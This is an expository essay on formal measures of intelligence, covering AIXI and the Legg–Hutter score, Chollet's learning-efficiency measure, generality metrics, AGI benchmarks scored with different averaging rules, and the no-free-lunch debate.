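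But AIXI doesn't get the best result in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the more practical example of Google's self-driving car system, which would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving but would be a safer driver, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads.

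Every agent's Legg–Hutter score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one computable environment gives no reward, whatever the agent does, which keeps every score below 1. Another always gives the full reward, so no score can be 0.

This ceiling comes from how the measure is defined, because Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment. Rescaling the scores could remove their upper limit, but no agent would rank above AIXI.

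### Why no program reaches the maximum

AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no program could carry out its calculations exactly, even with unlimited time and memory. One obstacle is that finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

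Leike and Hutter prove that programs can nevertheless get as close to the maximum as we like, for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first ten rounds account for all but about a thousandth of the total. A program that stored AIXI's first ten actions in a table, with an entry for each possible history, would therefore score within about 0.001 of the maximum. With ten possible percepts (observations with their rewards) per round, the table would need over a billion entries. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

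It follows that there is no best program. Every program scores below AIXI, and some other program always comes closer. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so one of them has the highest score, and getting closer to AIXI than that requires a longer program.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a related result about prediction. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every digit by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program itself, since reversing the predictions takes only a few extra lines of code. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

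A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts zero will be right about every digit after the first million. Legg also shows that one fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Any sequence that requires a more complex predictor must therefore have digits that take at least 2^n steps to compute, which is impractical for large n.

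Legg notes that the argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, so the result may still matter in practice. A fast predictor fails on some sequence that another program can generate almost as fast. For example, an opponent with a copy of a player's program could beat the player every time at guessing heads or tails. The results also apply to agents that earn rewards, because these agents have to predict what their actions will lead to.

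Mathematics is of limited help in finding powerful predictors. Legg proves that for any consistent set of axioms there is a limit on complexity. For any level above that limit, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a given program learns to predict every sequence up to that level, even if it does. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. This doesn't prevent anyone from building such a program, but they would have to judge it by experiment.

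### The choice of universal machine

The shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the length of that program. For Solomonoff induction, switching adds only a limited number of prediction errors. The choice of machine matters more for the Legg–Hutter score, because a translation program of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

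Leike and Hutter's 2015 results were much less encouraging. They showed how to choose a machine that makes AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish. For example, suppose an environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy "do nothing", but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose also that AIXI initially assigns this environment ten times the probability of all the ordinary ones together. As long as AIXI does nothing, this environment and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so the odds stay at ten to one. If it does anything else, it expects at most 1/11 of the full reward. It will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.1 of the full reward from that policy.

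Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. AIXI can do very badly with one, even at simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third digit right. AIXI will earn only a third of the points, although it could get half by tossing a coin.

An AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. If agents have a fixed lifetime, there is also a machine on which all policies score the same, because it randomly scrambles their actions before they take effect.

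AIXI is also Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard. For any policy and any rival, one can construct an environment that leads both to the first point where they act differently, and from then on rewards only the original policy.

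Requiring short translation programs to and from an ordinary machine would not reliably rule out such contrived machines. In the dogmatic example above, an ordinary program needs only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and an ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Someone would also still have to decide which machine is ordinary.

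Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such an average always amounts to using some single universal machine, and that some choice of weights produces any given universal machine's prior. Young also proves that a predictor's average disadvantage compared with the true source of the data shrinks to zero as the predictor sees more data, so a bad prior does no lasting harm to prediction. But an agent partly controls what data it sees, and a dogmatic AIXI never tries the actions that would show it was wrong.

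Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Once we fix a machine, there is a maximum score, but which other agents come close to it depends on the machine. In the toy example, swapping two complexities was enough to put the specialist ahead.

### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, neither can represent the other exactly, and the usual guarantee that their predictions will become accurate no longer applies.

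Adding the second player's policy to the first player's list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because the first player's best policy may then change. The second player has to consider this new policy, which may change the second player's best policy, and so on. The players need a list that already includes the policies of players who use it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a list. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. The programs for these universes can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program could. For example, a program can ask whether a weighted mixture of all the programs gives the next digit of a history a more than 70 percent chance of being a 1.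 This is circular, because the programs in the mixture use the same oracle. But the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists, as long as the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 70 percent. The agents' predictions then become accurate even in universes that contain other agents of the same kind.

Including the agent in its own model can also change which action is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. Classical game theory recommends betrayal even against an identical copy. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate with a copy because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. This relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, which the researchers adopted partly because it makes such cooperation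 possible. So the best policy for an embedded agent depends on a theory of choice as well as on a reference machine.

The embedded theory fixes a gap in AIXI, but it doesn't provide a ceiling that a real system could reach. No ordinary program can replace the theory's oracle, and agents that use this oracle can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Earlier work with a different kind of oracle allows unlimited planning, but that oracle is no easier to build.

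### Human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report to which Legg and Hutter contributed, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to place three levels of AI on one continuum. The lowest is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, even though they aren't yet general enough to count as AGI.

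Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about, so specialised systems such as AlphaGo don't count. As a rough standard, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 because people with better technology could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

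Universal AI, meaning AIXI, is at the far end of the continuum. Physical and logical limits, such as the speed of light, restrict any ASI that someone could build, but they don't affect AIXI's score. Genewein and colleagues treat the levels as a continuum partly because some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more compute. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence.

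Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally. They define AGI and ASI by comparison with people, mostly on tasks that people care about, while the score covers every computable task. Restricting it to tasks of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They also acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of usefulness in ours. Even if the score rises smoothly with compute, given ideal algorithms, real systems may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

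A fair comparison between a trained language model and AIXI would give AIXI the model's training data, because AIXI starts with no knowledge, while the model has already learned from huge amounts of text. Even then, Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI would eventually win as the set became broader.

Nobody knows where humans fall on this continuum. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. The answer also depends on the reference machine. If a program could in principle simulate a person's behaviour, then by Leike and Hutter's result that person scores within a thousandth of the maximum on some universal machine. AIXI scores at least as high as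 any human on any given machine, but without a reason to prefer one machine, we can't use the score to measure how far human intelligence is below the maximum.

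## Learning efficiency, breadth and ways of combining scores

The Legg–Hutter score does not depend on how an agent acquired its skill, and a high reward in one environment can offset a low one in another. Other definitions differ in one or both of these respects. Some measure how efficiently a system learns or how evenly it performs, and another compares AI with an educated human on each ability separately.

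### Intelligence as learning efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. Chollet doesn't measure skill alone because developers can raise it without making the system more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data.

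In an extreme case, a program could store a huge number of situations, each with a good response. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and repeat its response. With enough examples from any one video game, it could play that game well, but those examples wouldn't help it with a different game. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

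Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also work for other subjects. That is why we take chess skill as a sign of intelligence in people. We cannot infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

Chollet's formula gives a system credit for each task according to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

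Chollet's measure of intelligence weights each task by how much we value it, then averages over a chosen set of tasks. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter include every computable environment.

The last three quantities are relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program's information still missing given both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

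Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3. The second needs 0.7, because it has to see the same lessons several times to absorb them. Their ratios are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. If the training cases had covered everything in the test, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and both systems would score zero.

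Chollet illustrates generalisation with numbers labelled true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and the correct label is true. A longer program that stores the training cases and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A program can therefore need to be longer to handle new cases than to fit the training cases.

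Chollet also created ARC, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. The puzzles assume only the knowledge of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry that humans seem to have from very early in life. The test puzzles are meant to be new to both the system and its developers, so that nobody can get a high score by preparing for them.

### Whether it matters how an agent learned

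Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's fractions depend on the programming language. If 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing, the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the same fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The fractions also use the lengths of the shortest programs, which no program can calculate, even to within a fixed margin of error. The Legg–Hutter score has similar problems with its reference machine. Gurevich accepts that one could choose a sensible language and keep to it, and doesn't think Chollet's approach really depends on the mathematics.

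In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a survey of six definitions, Chen (2026) argues that learning efficiency is too far from what people mean by intelligence. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. A learner's speed also changes over time. If student A takes 10 hours to reach 90 percent on a test and 50 hours to reach 99 percent, while student B takes 20 and 30 hours, then A is more efficient at reaching 90 percent but B is more efficient at reaching 99 percent. Chollet requires a fixed level of skill for such comparisons, but the choice of level can determine which learner counts as more efficient.

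Chen also argues that the definition would put AI far above humans, because AI can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of examples. This objection is weaker, because Chollet's formula measures information rather than time, so a system that needs that many examples gets a lower score.

A more practical objection is that an agent that succeeds in every domain matters no matter how it learned. Suppose a system needs a thousand times as much practice as a person but can get it overnight in a simulation. Chollet's definition ranks it below the person, yet it would beat the person in every domain that someone could simulate. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when we only want a system to perform a particular task.

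The two views agree more about unfamiliar domains, where practice in advance is impossible. A government facing a new disease, for example, has to learn from the first few weeks of data. Learning efficiency therefore predicts success well where data are scarce. This is a reason to include unfamiliar domains when measuring success, as the goal-based definition does, but it doesn't require redefining intelligence as learning efficiency.

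Chen's preferred definition combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The second part is necessary because prediction alone doesn't distinguish someone who foresees rain and takes an umbrella from someone who foresees it and leaves the umbrella at home. Chen reaches this definition using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. By these criteria, Chen finds the definition based on goals and environments simple but too broad, because it might count tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive freezing and high pressure, as intelligent.

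Tardigrades aren't a convincing counterexample, because their bodies, rather than the actions they choose, let them survive extreme conditions. Benefiting from a prediction means getting an outcome the agent wants, so half of Chen's definition is again about achieving goals. The other half, prediction, is a plausible account of how agents achieve them.

### Separating generality from capability

A system's strength doesn't determine how general it is. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first looks more general, and its scores vary much less. But if the fifth task is much harder than the rest, the second agent may simply have reached its limit.

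Hernández-Orallo therefore takes difficulty into account. A perfectly general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the agent's curve. Spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it, and it grows if the agent fails at easy tasks while solving harder ones.

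For example, suppose ten domains of equal size each have tasks of difficulty 0 to 10. A weak agent solves every task up to difficulty 3 in all ten domains and nothing harder. Its capability is 3, its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0, and its generality is infinite. A strong agent solves every task in eight domains and none in the other two. Its capability is 8, but its spread is √(80 − 64) = 4, so its generality is 0.25.

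High generality makes an agent predictable. If a perfectly general agent can solve one task, it can solve all easier ones, and the more capable of two such agents can do everything the other can. One agent can be more capable than another without being less general. Two of Hernández-Orallo's example agents have capabilities of 10.5 and 14.5 but the same generality, 3.98.

However, the measure gives some odd results. In the ten-domain example, an agent that masters one domain and an agent that masters nine both have a spread of 3, so both count as more general than the agent that masters eight. An agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero and so counts as perfectly general. Generality in this sense is mostly about how well difficulty predicts success, and it is a poor guide to breadth unless one also knows the agent's capability.

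The result also depends on how one measures difficulty. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. On a scale based on human effort, the calculator solves some hard tasks while failing at many easy ones.

### Generality as the only target

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate AI for generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that systems should perform well on many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. It concludes that only the first is necessary.

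To illustrate this, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and their robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports but can't find one, because the sports make incompatible demands.

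The comparison between the two robots is unfair, because only the one that succeeded at polo had trained for it. If the sports really make incompatible demands, the engineer who optimises for all of them at once should also have trouble.

Dhar and colleagues have a better argument, based on multitask learning, in which one system learns many tasks together. They extend a standard result to show that, with n tasks, the bound on the gap between measured and true performance shrinks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound is about a tenth as large as with one. But this applies to new tasks only if they come from the same pool as the tested ones. A system's results on a hundred kinds of office work may be little help in predicting how it would handle a hostage negotiation.

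The paper also defines generality in two ways. The first is average performance over all tasks. Dhar and colleagues then point out that an average can't distinguish a system that fails at easy tasks from one that fails at hard ones, and switch to the reciprocal of spread. They credit this measure to Hernández-Orallo, but their formula for spread differs from his and grows as an agent solves harder tasks. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 therefore has a generality of 0.67, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has only 0.11.

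Almost anyone would prefer the second agent, so generality in this sense can't be the only target. The paper still makes a good case for testing systems on a broad and changing set of tasks. Whether a single underlying ability helps explain the results is a separate question, which depends on how scores on different tests correlate.

### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical studies of human test scores. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*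 (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and use ten components, each worth 10 percent of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
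| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now out of date, so these figures are useful mainly for showing how the method works.

These abilities are different from domains. Working memory, for instance, helps with chess, cooking and law, none of which has its own score. The human standard also caps each score, so the 100 percent ceiling comes from the measure. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solved famous open problems would score no higher.

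A system might also get full marks without being good at pursuing goals on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. Under a goal-based definition, a system that passes every test but can't complete a long project would be less intelligent than one that can do both.

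GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage because they couldn't keep learning from new experiences. Users can partly get around this by putting everything relevant into a very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. But its total score is the sum of ten equally weighted scores, so a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage at all. The paper acknowledges that such a total would be misleading and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside it.

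### Averages that punish weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the simple average with a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p determines how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

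| Averaging rule | Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The uneven system narrowly beats the even one on the arithmetic mean and loses by every other rule in the table.

Fourati's overall score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. It reduces GPT-4's result from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent. The 58 comes from an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Fourati also applies the method to 17 AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67 percent, while the arithmetic mean of its results is 72 percent.

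A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16 percent. A replacement number a thousand times larger would raise the mean to 32 percent, and one a million times smaller would lower it to 4 percent. The overall score depends less on this choice, because half of it comes from values of p above 0.

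Improving a weak area raises the stricter averages much more than it raises the arithmetic mean. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for scoring 30 percent instead of 0 on long-term memory storage. With Hendrycks and colleagues' latest figures, this adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but lifts the geometric mean from zero to about 54 percent.

As evidence for the new score, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to the 18 and 10 percent that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's benchmark. GPT-4's 7 percent is close to the 6 percent it scored on another reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, since a harder or easier benchmark would have given different percentages.

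Averages that give extra weight to low scores can also make a hard test look like a missing ability. On the 17 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58 percent and a geometric mean of 40 percent. The geometric mean is lower partly because GPT-5.1 scored 1 percent on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Without that benchmark, its geometric mean would be 50 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 94 percent on another mathematics contest, so its low score on Apex doesn't mean it lacks mathematical ability. Hernández-Orallo's curves avoid this problem by treating difficulty separately.

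Even a true score of zero on one ability may not matter much. A completely deaf lawyer would score zero on auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but can still win cases by using text and sign language. Long-term memory is harder to do without. How much a weakness matters depends on whether other abilities or tools can compensate for it, which no averaging formula can determine.

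### Choosing an averaging rule

The arithmetic mean suits separate tasks when failing one doesn't spoil the others. Suppose a help desk gets equal numbers of three kinds of question, and staff can handle any the system gets wrong. A system that correctly answers 90, 90 and 10 percent of the three kinds will resolve more cases than one that answers 60 percent of each. More common or more important questions should have more weight.

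The geometric mean is better for jobs where every step must succeed. Suppose a project has three independent steps, each requiring a different ability. The uneven system finishes it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 percent, and the even system with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these products.

The minimum score is appropriate when an opponent can choose the contest. If a company's network is perfectly defended against nine kinds of attack but not a tenth, the attacker will use the tenth. The highest score may matter most for judging how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to create a pandemic virus could arrive before artificial general intelligence.

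The Legg–Hutter score couldn't use an agent's lowest result across all environments, because those environments include one that never gives reward, so every agent would score zero. Any rule that penalizes poor performance in individual domains needs a limited list of domains in which success is possible.

A general description of a system is more informative if it reports capability and breadth separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Morris and colleagues that does this, with one scale for how well a system performs and another for how many kinds of task it can handle. Two systems may then have no overall ranking, but a buyer can see which one suits the job.

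## Whether any intelligence can be fully general

A fully general system would do well in every domain. Some researchers think no such system is possible, and a few conclude that general intelligence doesn't exist. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method of learning or problem-solving does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on some problems must then do badly on others, so every success is a kind of specialisation. On this view humans are specialists too, and we seem general only because we are unaware of the problems we can't solve.

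The theorem is true, but whether the rest of the argument follows depends on whether average performance over all possible problems matters in our world, and on how broadly we define "general".

### Three mushrooms

Suppose a forager finds three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, each either edible or poisonous. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The forager learns whether A and B are edible and has to guess about C. The table shows for which combinations each of three simple rules gives the right answer.

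| A | B | C | Guess that C is like B | Guess that C is unlike B | Always guess edible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong | right |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right | wrong |
| edible | poisonous | edible | wrong | right | right |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | edible | right | wrong | right |
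| poisonous | edible | poisonous | wrong | right | wrong |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better or worse. Whatever the forager learns about A and B, two combinations remain, one with C edible and one with C poisonous, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. This holds for all 16 possible rules, since a rule picks one of two guesses for each of four possible findings.

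*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version with repeated guesses. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Each rule makes three correct predictions in one history, two in three histories, one in three histories and none in the last. So all the rules have the same average score and the same spread of scores.

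In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved general versions of the theorem for learning from examples and, with William Macready, for search. Search here means looking for the best option by trying options one at a time. The theorems count only cases the system hasn't seen, because memory helps with the others.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that the theorems apply even to how researchers choose between learning methods. Researchers usually hold back part of their data, test each method on it, and keep the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst would work just as well on new cases.

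### What a uniform average assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving all eight mushroom combinations equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, even though it looks neutral. If the combinations are equally likely, the facts about A and B carry no information about C. Likewise, with a thousand kinds of mushroom, even if the first 999 are edible, the chance that the last one is edible is still one half. Because the evidence is worthless under this assumption, no rule uses it better than another.

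Suppose instead that mushrooms from the same wood tend to be alike. Give the all-edible and all-poisonous combinations a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six 1/12 each. Guessing that C is like B is now right two thirds of the time, guessing the opposite one third, and always guessing "edible" half. The Legg–Hutter score restores differences between methods in the same way, by giving simple environments more weight.

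Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes exactly when the theorem holds for search. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if scrambling any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. Suppose the problem is to find the highest point on a map by checking one square at a time. For all methods to perform equally well, a set of maps that includes a smooth hill would also have to include every map made by cutting up the hill and shuffling the squares.

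Real landscapes aren't like that, and Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to be either. Such sets are also rare. The eight mushroom combinations can form 255 sets, and only 15 meet the condition. With ten kinds of mushroom, the share falls to about 1 in 10^305.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on coins and octopuses

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

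Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main point is that the real world has patterns, and that some ways of finding patterns work much more widely than others. He compares several ways to predict a series of coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from the flips so far:

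probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After a couple of hundred flips of the 73 percent coin, it does about as well as the predictor designed for that coin, and it works for any other bias too. But it ignores the order of the flips. If they repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the probability it gives heads approaches 1/3, while a person soon predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method behind AIXI, would learn any pattern that a short program can produce.

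Each of these predictors handles a wider range of coins than the one before, and does only slightly worse on the coins the earlier one suited. If a fair coin lands heads 100 times in 200 flips, Laplace's rule gives that exact sequence about one eleventh of the probability given by a predictor that always assigns even odds. If a biased coin lands heads 146 times in 200, Laplace's rule gives the sequence over 200 million times more probability than the even-odds predictor does. Only someone who expected almost every coin to be fair would prefer the even-odds predictor.

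Yudkowsky argues that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't because humans solve a much broader problem. The Moon is similar enough to Earth that learning from experience works there. For example, an electron's charge is the same from one measurement to the next. In a universe where the future had nothing to do with the past, humans would stop functioning, but no other way of learning would do better.

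Inferring that "every success is specialisation" from "no method wins on average" relies on a very broad meaning of "specialised". Anything that learns has to expect some patterns more than others. If that is enough to make it a specialist, then AIXI is a specialist in computable worlds, and the word no longer distinguishes a human from an octopus or a chess engine.

### How structured real problems are

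Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data look like a uniform draw from all possible data. They measured compression, because random data almost never compress much. The chance that a random string has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself is below 1 in 10^29. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, such as the category of each picture. For most datasets, this saved far more space than chance could explain.

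Different domains also share some of their structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and flight delays into images, then trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables have no spatial layout, the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their errors.

These datasets aren't a fair sample of all problems, because people collect data where they expect to find a pattern. They don't publish benchmarks on predicting lottery numbers, for example. But this bias matters less for the goal-based definition, because people also tend to pursue goals where they expect their actions to have predictable results.

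A single system can be broad even if each of its methods is narrow, because it can use held-back data to choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues find that choosing this way causes little overfitting. If someone tests 1,000 methods on 10,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, a standard bound gives at least a 95 percent chance that its true error rate is no more than about 2 percentage points above the measured one, as long as new cases come from the same source.

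Wolpert never claimed that real problems follow a uniform distribution, and he replies that ruling one out doesn't tell anyone which method to use. In a wood where C is usually unlike B, the combinations aren't equally likely either, but the forager should bet on the opposite rule. Past success doesn't show which method will do better next without a further assumption. If one professor's methods have always beaten another's, there are as many possible universes in which the ranking flips tomorrow as universes in which it doesn't.

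This is the problem of induction, which philosophers have discussed since David Hume in the eighteenth century. It applies equally to physics, medicine and the belief that bread will nourish us tomorrow. Anyone who accepts these already assumes that the world has lasting patterns, and general intelligence needs no stronger assumption.

### The part of the theorem that survives

Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker result that doesn't involve averages. For any fixed rule that turns data into conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and another rule does well. So no learner is universal, and a fully general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible.

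However, this doesn't make all learners equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a proof by the philosopher Gordon Belot that, for some kinds of prediction, every learner can be improved on by another that succeeds wherever the first one does and in other situations too. In these cases, one intelligence can be more general than another even though none is completely general.

### LeCun and Hassabis

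The argument became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which he said humans are terrible at compared with machines because we don't have the speed or memory to explore enough possible sequences of moves.

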